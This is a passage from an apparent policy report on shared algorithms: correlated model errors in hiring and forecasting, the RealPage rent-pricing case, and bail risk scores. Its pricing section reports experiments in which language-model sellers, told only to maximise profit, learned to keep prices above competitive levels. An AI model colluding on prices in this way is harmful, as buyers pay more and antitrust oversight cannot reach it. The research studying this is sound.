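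Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, so these figures may overstate the harm.

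When each simulated firm had one job to fill, firms made the best hires by using the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Forecasting avoids the problem of tempting wrong answers, since events eventually show who was right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

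Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". They would be worth 1.18 independent sources under the formula above. But the correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose half of all questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters independently pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the random picks contribute 1/12. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 1/12) = 0.75. Two forecasters who both knew the true probability of every event would have a correlation of 1.

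Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with people, though it could partly reflect a period in which unusually few of the events happened.

### Whether people have absorbed the models' errors

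Spiro next tested whether the Metaculus community had moved toward the models' forecasts after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions that were open at the time, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it had also moved toward what eventually happened. After allowing for the outcome, the community had moved an estimated 2% or so of the distance to the models' forecasts. The margin of error ran from −3% to 7%, so the true figure could be zero.

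This null result is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. By the study's own figures, raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,300 questions, well above the 500 that Spiro suggests. The second forecast also came only two months after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro compared it with the forecasts of models that didn't yet exist, so nobody could have consulted them.

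Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to copy a chatbot, since their average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models. Even if a few did, they would hardly change the forecast the site reports, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. An official who asks a much better model to explain an unfamiliar subject has more reason to accept the answer.

Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases across five topics closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests the models learned these errors from human writing. If so, consulting a model might add no new mistakes but remove a chance to hear from someone who disagrees. Five topics are too few to establish this, and after ChatGPT the resemblance disappeared instead of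 growing stronger.

### The case against alarm

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, also criticizes the alarm it helped to start. He and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue that monoculture needn't shut more people out of work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Once one firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up may come first at the next. Kim's interview simulation produced its exclusion figures because each firm could interview the same people.

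The algorithm still affects who is left out. A shared algorithm that ranked one group last would exclude that group everywhere. But with separate algorithms, people can also be left out even if no firm ranks them last, for example if every firm ranks them second. Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect either system to exclude social groups more often. They add that a single ranking is easier to inspect for discrimination.

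The same people needn't lose out every year either, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. Separate algorithms that are collectively accurate may also keep choosing the same people. The argument about new qualifications and experience is less convincing in a case like Behm's, where the algorithm seems to have penalised something that more experience wouldn't change.

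Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture makes effort pointless or encourages people to game the system. When every decision-maker uses the same algorithm, a person can use the same trick on all of them. But separate algorithms favor people who can send more applications. Kim's simulation supports this point. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

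Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Suppose two restaurants open, and each visitor goes to the one with the better reviews so far. If everyone sees the same reviews, a few bad evenings at the start can lead everyone to stop going to the better restaurant. If the town has several groups that don't share reviews, at least one of them is likely to keep going there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often. They also note that large platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that a few adventurous customers can generate enough information for everybody.

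### How much a hiring market can lose

In a generalised version of the hiring model, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that firms acting selfishly get at least half of the best total value they could achieve in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no firm would gain by being the only one to change its source of advice. Equivalently, the "price of anarchy", which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, is at most 2.

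The proof starts with the people firms would hire in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, other firms may have hired some of them earlier. If the people hired earlier account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half of the best total. If they don't, people worth more than half of the best total were still available when the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement made their choices. Each of those firms could have switched to the source it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, hired someone at least as good. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms' actual hires must be worth at least as much as those available people.

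The theorem rules out only the most extreme harm, since a loss of half would still be disastrous for most labour markets. In the three-candidate example, the ratio is only 1.014, and the total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff.

The theorem also requires that, wherever a ranking puts everyone else, it is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates ahead of the worse one as behind. If bias can make the right order up to 20% less likely than the wrong one, the limit on the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.6. With no restriction on bias, the ratio can grow with the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a shared model that systematically underrates some people, which is the case critics fear most.

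### A market that corrected part of the problem

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested newer models than Kim or Spiro did: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the simulation, 50 companies each had one load of freight to send every day for 30 days. For each load, a language model received a list of up to 20 carriers, with their prices, customer ratings and other details, and ranked its top three.

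In the main version, where GPT made the choices, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day. The most popular carrier was the same when Claude or Gemini chose from the same set. The companies couldn't see one another's choices, so they weren't copying each other.

The favourite couldn't carry everyone's freight, so companies had to use other carriers. It also raised its price. Over the month, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% to 42%, still above the 18% that random choice would have given. New carriers with no reviews got work and built up accurate ratings. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost business more slowly but ended up with a similar share. Most of the shift away from the favourite therefore seems to have come from its limited capacity.

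This correction raised average prices by about 80% and halved the companies' gains from trade. In some simulated markets, three carriers still had more than 60% of recent first choices at the end. Telling companies how much room each carrier had left worked much better. It cut the final concentration by about a third and doubled the companies' gains, because they avoided the initial rush.

All 50 companies used nearly the same prompt, so real companies would probably agree less on the first day. But the experiment shows that similar models can make similar choices without locking a market into them. Whether the concentration lasts depends partly on rules unrelated to the models.

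### What carries over from hiring to information

Several of these reassurances depend on scarcity. A firm that hires someone takes that person off the market, and a full lorry can't take another load. But a million people can read the same misleading summary without making it harder for anyone else to get, so no shortage pushes readers toward a different source the way full lorries pushed companies toward different carriers.

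The argument about a fixed number of jobs also applies, roughly, to loans and college places, but not to a fact that every search tool leaves out. The price-of-anarchy result concerns firms that take turns choosing from a shrinking pool, whereas an electorate makes one choice for everyone, so no one else can pick an option it overlooked.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss a case without scarcity, in which every film jury could give its prize to the same actor. Audiences would then watch only the first ceremony, so later juries have a reason to differ. News outlets have a similar reason to look for stories that their rivals' software missed, but a ministry that summarises consultation responses does not. Incentives may also affect models less than people. Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and others in which people diversified when they earned more by differing, while language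 models kept making similar choices.

The point about restaurants applies more directly to information than to hiring. Firms have to try lesser-known candidates because they can't all hire the same person, but readers can all click on the same article. If they do, a feed that learns from their clicks may never collect data on whether they would have preferred another.

In every case, one can object that people's errors were never independent. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Editors with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same stories. Any harm from monoculture therefore depends on how much a shared model increases the correlation between errors, and on whether it is accurate enough to make up for that increase.

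The variance of 100 officials' average error is about a fifth of one official's if their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. If they all start repeating the same model's estimate, the group's average gets worse unless the model's error variance is below about a fifth of an official's. A model could therefore improve every official's estimate and still make the group's average worse. This matters less if the officials work on separate questions and nobody combines their answers.

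### Whether combining models restores diversity

Decision-makers could average the estimates of several models. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 1,000 job candidates. Firms made better hires when each relied on its own estimates than when all relied on one equally accurate set. They did best when all used the average of every firm's estimates, because each hire then drew on all the available information.

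But the simulation gave every firm independent errors, which real models don't have. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that such an average is practical. Including every hiring manager's judgement, for example, would mean asking them all, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. And if every institution uses the same average, each one makes fewer mistakes, but they all make the same ones.

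In the freight simulation, dividing the companies among GPT, Claude and Gemini reduced the final concentration only from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' tests, this method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker because it counted shared mistakes as correct. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a supervisor may mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation.

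In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when several models trained on the same data will avoid failing together. Their theory covers systems that sort cases into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. A model may get a case wrong because of random choices during training, in which case retraining may help, or because the data lack the necessary information.

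Suppose a model has probability *q* of misjudging a particular case. If *k* models learn from separate data, the chance that all of them misjudge it is *q*ᵏ. With three models and a *q* of 10%, that is one in a thousand. For models that learn from the same data, Cohen and colleagues prove that when *q* is below one half, the chance is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here ρ is the upper limit on how often a model's answer would change if it were trained on a different sample with the same random choices. The guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples. If ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of samples, three models have at most a 2.7% chance of failing together. That is better than the 10% for a single model, but training the models on separate data would give a much stronger guarantee.

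Retraining doesn't help if the data are missing a group of people. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to the group and the data contain 1,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37% chance that none of the records comes from the group, in which case every model may misjudge its members. With 5,000 records, the chance falls below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that situations like this can require extra data even when someone trains many models. For example, if each model is allowed to be wrong about at most 1% of cases, the proof applies to up to 49 models. Extra data won't help if the source never includes the group, as with people who don't write online.

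Language models are far more complicated than the systems in this theory, but they share much of their training text, so the same limit probably applies. A ministry that wants to check a summary will therefore do better to have a person read a random sample of the original responses than to use another model. Even that check is imperfect if Spiro is right that the models learned some of their errors from people.

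## Shared price recommendations in housing, fuel and online markets

Sellers that share pricing software can profit from it while their customers pay more, whereas employers that share a hiring model can end up worse off themselves. Prices are easier to study than opinions because sellers keep records of them. Pricing software could raise prices in two ways. One vendor could collect data from many competing sellers and advise them all, or each seller could run its own learning program and the programs could settle on high prices without communicating. Economists call prices "supracompetitive" when they are higher than they would be if each seller pursued only its own immediate profit.

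### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The plaintiffs' amended complaint, available on the government site GovInfo, gives their account of how RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), worked.

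Landlords gave RealPage private records of applications, renewals and the rents tenants paid after discounts. These records covered more than 16 million apartments, although RealPage's YieldStar and AIRM programs priced only about 3 million. Every night, AIRM forecast how many apartments in a building would fall vacant and how many people would apply for them. If leasing didn't match the forecast, it recommended a new rent, using an estimate of how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price. If leasing was on track but competitors' rents had risen, it recommended an increase anyway.

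Some of the software's rules favoured higher rents. It wouldn't recommend a rent below the bottom of a smoothed range of competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the top. It recommended higher rents for leases that would end when many others did, but didn't recommend lower rents for those ending at quieter times. When a building lacked enough records of its own, the software used records from another building. According to the complaint, competitors whose estimates relied on similar records would receive increasingly similar recommendations.

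Property managers could accept all of a day's recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a business reason each time. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's superior. An optional setting accepted recommendations automatically, with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) repeats press reports that landlords accepted 80 to 90% of RealPage's recommendations. According to the complaint, landlords accepted only 40 to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 by RealPage's own definition, which requires the final rent to be within 1% of the recommendation. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The last figure is weak evidence of influence, because it would also include a manager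 who ignored a recommended increase of 4% and kept the previous day's rent. None of these figures shows what landlords would have charged without the software.

### The effect on rents

Software can raise rents without weakening competition. If it detects changes in demand sooner than a person would, landlords who use it will charge more in a boom but less in a slump. Calder-Wang and Kim tested this with annual data from 50 US metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used pricing software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than comparable buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. Better forecasting therefore explains part of the software's effect on rents.

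Calder-Wang and Kim then looked at neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same software. Better forecasting alone should make rents and occupancy rise or fall together. Instead, these buildings had higher rents and lower occupancy, as they might if they belonged to one owner. Differences in costs could cause the same pattern, so they also modelled how renters in ten cities chose between buildings. The model fitted the rents better when they assumed that users of the same software maximised their joint profit than when they assumed that each building maximised its own.

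They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and users of Lease Rent Options, a rival product that RealPage bought in 2017. This suggests that sharing a vendor mattered. If each program had learned on its own to avoid price cuts, coordination would probably not have been limited to users of the same product.

Landlords can charge more together because tenants have fewer places to go. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two figures from Calder-Wang and Kim's work. A typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 4.79% of its demand, but if all buildings raised their rents by 1%, they would lose only about 1.93%. In a standard textbook formula, the most profitable rent is

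rent = cost × e/(e − 1)

where *e* is the percentage of demand lost when the rent rises by 1%. If an apartment costs $1,000 a month to provide, a building acting alone would charge $1,264. Suppose a fifth of a city's apartments set rents jointly. The Council, which advises the US president, draws a straight line between the two figures to estimate such cases. This gives an *e* of about 4.22 and a rent of $1,311, which is 3.7% higher.

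Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though their figures multiply to $1.26 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. The Council's estimate doesn't confirm the earlier one, because it assumes that landlords coordinated and cites the same research as support. It also relies on metropolitan-area averages. It leaves out landlords who didn't use the software but could raise their rents when competitors did, so the total cost could be higher.

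Even the smaller estimate is open to dispute. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling data can change prices even if every landlord pursues only its own profit. According to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, landlords gain little from coordinating when most apartments are occupied. A nearly full building can't take many tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so competition is already weak. The data also end in 2019, the year before RealPage introduced AIRM.

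### The settlement and the state laws

The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the agreement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage can't use competitors' private data to calculate a recommendation, with narrow exceptions. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from current leases. Limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases equally, and RealPage can't make it harder for landlords to reject its advice. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

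RealPage paid no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The company denies breaking the law and described the changes as "already made or planned", RISMedia (2025) reports. Under the settlement, landlords can still share a vendor but not current private data, so researchers can test whether the shared data caused the coordination. If it did, the effect on rents should shrink, but the effect could remain if similar software was enough.

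In a separate private lawsuit, 26 firms, including the landlord Greystar, agreed to pay $141.8 million without admitting liability, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. Nine states are still suing RealPage, and in October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss their case, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026).

States have also passed new laws. In October 2025, California banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. New York went further and banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage challenged this ban, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it on 29 September 2026.

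The federal judge who partially blocked New York's law on rent-pricing software treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, but called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). One problem was that the law also covered advice based entirely on public data. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) adds that New York has asked the court to reconsider and that a ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, prohibits landlords from paying for certain "coordinator" services.

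Federal appeals courts disagree about how existing antitrust law applies to shared pricing tools. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, one court recently revived claims against casino-hotels in Atlantic City, widening its disagreement with another court.

### Whether RealPage was in charge

RealPage comes close to meeting both conditions for a controlling agent, intention and power. The complaint alleges that the company often told clients that a "rising tide raises all ships". A RealPage vice president said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry back. If this account is accurate, RealPage wanted landlords' rents to rise together. It also had the power to change the software for all its customers, as the settlement required.

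RealPage needed landlords' cooperation to raise rents, but they may have given it most of the control over pricing. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports New Jersey's allegation that all but one of the accused landlords largely handed over their pricing decisions. Some landlords also exchanged information directly. According to the federal complaint, one company raised its limit on rent increases for existing tenants after learning what a competitor was achieving.

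The American Antitrust Institute's *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) describes the company's alleged role as an "algorithmic cartel manager". A manager coordinates prices deliberately, as in a familiar kind of cartel, so the RealPage case is good evidence that a shared intermediary can move prices but poor evidence that this can happen without anyone intending it.

### Programs that learn not to cut prices

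Calvano and three other economists (2020) tested whether programs could keep prices high without a common adviser. They gave each simulated seller its own Q-learning program, which estimates how much long-term profit each price will bring in a given situation. After every round, the program adjusts its estimate using the profit just earned and the estimated future profit. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others.

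Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used almost the same simulated market. In its simplest version, two sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

units, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the sellers' prices. If each seller considers only the current round, both charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3. If both charged 1.92, they would earn 33.7 each, the most they could make together. But one seller could then cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41.2, leaving its rival with 20.1.

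As with the two news outlets, a threat of retaliation can remove this temptation. If the rival responded to a price cut by charging 1.47 forever, cutting the price would be worthwhile only for a seller that valued each round at less than about 40% of the one before. Calvano's programs learned a milder punishment that nobody had programmed into them. They responded to a price cut with several rounds of low prices, which gradually rose back to their earlier level.

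Critics object that Q-learning takes too long to train and that competitors can exploit it. The result also depends on the program and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. But when both sellers used UCB, a method that favours prices it hasn't tried much, prices stayed near the maximum.

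Slow learning doesn't necessarily protect customers. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices. Even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, or about ten weeks at one a minute. Costs and demand in a real market could change long before the programs finished learning.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Calder-Wang and Kim summarise it, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing software in markets with two competitors, but not in markets with only one station. If the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay, prices should also have risen where there was no competitor, so the finding suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden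 changes in their pricing. The comparison also doesn't show whether competing stations used programs that learned separately or software from a shared supplier.

Online sellers can raise prices with much simpler software. "Repricers" automatically set a seller's price by a rule based on a rival's price, and they usually don't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim cite two studies that found these tools can lead to higher prices. The seller chooses the rule, so learning isn't needed to explain the increase.

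### Language models as sellers

Large language models avoid the long training period because they can follow written instructions from the start. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each copy received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-term profit but didn't suggest cooperating or mention that its competitor was also a computer.

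The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the model should avoid actions that undermined profit. The second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and close to the maximum joint profit. When asked, models given the first prompt also answered that lower prices increase sales, so the wording seems to have changed which goals guided their pricing rather than the information they had.

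Fish and colleagues then replaced some of the models' notes with warnings about price wars. The models charged substantially more, which shows that such notes can affect prices. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes contained "price war" or "pricing war", so concern about price wars may explain only part of the effect. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents using a DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion. Three agents took 208 rounds and four took 542, while five didn't reach it within 1,000. If sellers changed their prices daily, 195 rounds would take more than six months.

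Prices also depend on what information the models receive and how they choose prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose one price each round. When the models instead saw summaries and set the odds of charging various prices for the next 25 rounds, two competing copies moved toward the competitive price. A company could therefore affect the whole market through a technical choice made only to save money.

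Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started using generative AI for pricing in real markets, but that doesn't show that their prices have risen as a result.

### Whose control is at stake

When sellers' programs learn separately, high prices can result without anyone intending them. Fish and colleagues instructed the programs only to seek profit. Either of the two sellers could bring prices down by undercutting the other, but it might lose money by doing so. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that notices its software keeping prices high and leaves it running is harder to excuse than one that doesn't know.

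Sellers haven't lost control if they wanted higher profits and got them. Their high prices aren't a coordination failure either, because the sellers are better off than if they competed. Tenants and other buyers pay more, but they never set prices collectively, and were instead protected by being able to choose a cheaper seller.

The public uses antitrust law to keep businesses competing, and it could lose this collective control. In the RealPage case, prosecutors could point to contracts, shared data and emails between landlords. The part of federal antitrust law they used against this conduct prohibits agreements, but there may be no agreement when programs learn separately. California's law requires a conspiracy, and New Jersey's targets the use of a coordinator. If separate programs learned to keep prices high in real markets, these laws might not apply, even if regulators could measure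 exactly how much more people were paying.

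## Risk scores and recommendations in courts, welfare agencies and hospitals

Judges can usually ignore a recommended bail decision and, unlike landlords who accept a recommended rent, do not expect to profit from following it. Legislatures and agencies adopt scoring systems because they hope to shift thousands of decisions in a chosen direction, such as toward jailing fewer people or giving more help to the sickest patients. Whether they succeed depends on what officials do with the advice.

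### From a record to a recommendation

From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky's courts used a risk-scoring system that anyone could work through by hand. A court employee interviewed each person after arrest and answered twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a set number of points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the list. A pending case added 7 points. An earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and less than a year at a local address added 2 each. A person with all four scored 13, which counted as "moderate" risk. If the employee also couldn't verify the person's means of support, the score rose to 14, which counted as "high" risk.

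The employee then phoned a judge and reported the risk level and the facts of the case. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require bail, the money a defendant must post to leave jail before trial.

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. A recommendation adds a policy choice about what to do at each level of risk. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges require no money bail from anyone scoring below 14, which covered 90% of cases. At the time, judges were granting such lenient terms to only 32% of defendants. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges already did, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024).

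The score is also a proxy for what a court needs to know. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that the score predicts what people will do if the judge doesn't intervene, not whether intervening would help. Some defendants would reoffend, or stay out of trouble, whatever the judge decides. Among the rest, bail would prevent some from committing a crime and provoke others to commit one. Two people with the same score may therefore need opposite decisions.

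Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Frequent agreement with the machine doesn't prove that an official has this bias, because a careful official would also agree with good advice. It is better evidence if officials follow advice that is wrong, or change their decisions when the advice changes but the facts don't.

### Kentucky's judges and the new advice

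Kentucky's judges already heard defendants' risk levels before the new law, and the method of calculating them stayed the same. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions. Albright tested this with about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

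Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among defendants the recommendation covered, and by about 50% among those just below the cutoff. This is strong evidence that decisions can depend on an intermediary's output even when the underlying facts stay the same. But the recommendation came in a statute, so judges may have been deferring to lawmakers more than to software.

Albright thinks the recommendation helped protect judges' reputations. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can see it when a judge keeps a harmless person in jail. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. This would differ from automation bias, since a judge could check every detail of a case and still prefer the choice that is safer for their reputation. The pattern of decisions fits this explanation,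 although it isn't direct evidence of what the judges were thinking.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court employee a brief reason, such as "flight risk". They evidently did so often, since adding 10 to 15 points to the earlier 32% suggests that they still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. Black defendants also benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the advice. The uniform recommendation therefore widened the racial gap, though its designers had no evident wish to do so.

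Megan Stevenson studied the same reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. She found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released before trial, and the effects eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences rose slightly. The two studies are compatible because Albright measured the terms that judges set soon after the law, while Stevenson also followed whether people got out of jail. New terms don't always change who is released, since some defendants would have paid the bail anyway.

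Judges can also use risk scores as cover for harsher decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public and avoid criticism. If judges mention a score only when it supports their decision, court records will make scores look more influential than they are.

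### A score that moved sentences but not the total

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a target of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. To choose whom to divert, its sentencing commission used the records of 1,500 offenders to build a score that predicted new felony convictions within three years. From July 2002, judges across the state received a worksheet with a box recommending "alternative punishment" for people who scored below a cutoff.

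*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose risk scores were just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with otherwise very similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

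Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, so the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders statewide didn't change. Reoffending didn't clearly fall either, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

One reason is that judges had goals other than minimizing reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as riskier, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. By overriding the recommendations, judges therefore thwarted the policy and protected young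 defendants, whom the score treated severely.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, much as Albright argues for Kentucky. This explanation is a guess, and the estimate rests on a small group, since sex offenders made up about 3% of cases. Still, the recommendation system apparently moved a collective outcome in a direction that its designers opposed.

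These averages also hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk* describes the use of risk assessment in Virginia as "highly variable" and reports divided attitudes in a survey of judges. Such variation limits the correlated errors that a shared model could cause, but it also means a defendant's treatment depends on which judge hears the case.

### Showing the score to some judges and hiding it from others

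Two randomised trials tested a newer instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce risk scores for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. Each jurisdiction then applies its own formula to turn those scores into a recommendation.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the risk assessment, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Either way, the judge saw a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 943 cases in which the assessment was hidden and 948 in which the judge saw it.

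The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties, and judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges departed from each kind of recommendation, calculated from the two trials' published figures. Where the assessment was hidden, a departure means that the judge's choice differed from the recommendation the judge would have seen.

| Departure from the recommendation | Dane County, hidden | Dane County, shown | Utah, hidden | Utah, shown |
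|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanded money despite a recommendation to release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Released without money despite a stricter recommendation | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Judges agreed with the assessment somewhat more often when they saw it. In Dane County, overall agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 75%. The share of people who had to post money stayed at about 25%, because extra releases and extra demands for bail cancelled out. In Utah, judges released people without requiring money in 24% of cases, up from 18%. But they still rejected nearly three-quarters of the recommendations to release, which is hard to reconcile with strong automation bias.

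It is harder to tell whether the advice made decisions more accurate, because when a judge refuses to release someone without bail, nobody can see what that person would have done if released. In each group, some share *s* of people would cause no trouble if released without bail. Researchers can measure the share *r* who were released without bail and caused no trouble, so judges demanded bail unnecessarily from a share *s* − *r*. Nobody knows *s*, but randomisation should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's figure from the other's.

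Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Dane County judges' accuracy when they saw the risk score. The score alone would have made more errors than the judges about missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judges. Accuracy here covers only predictions of behaviour after release, not fairness or the harm that jail does.

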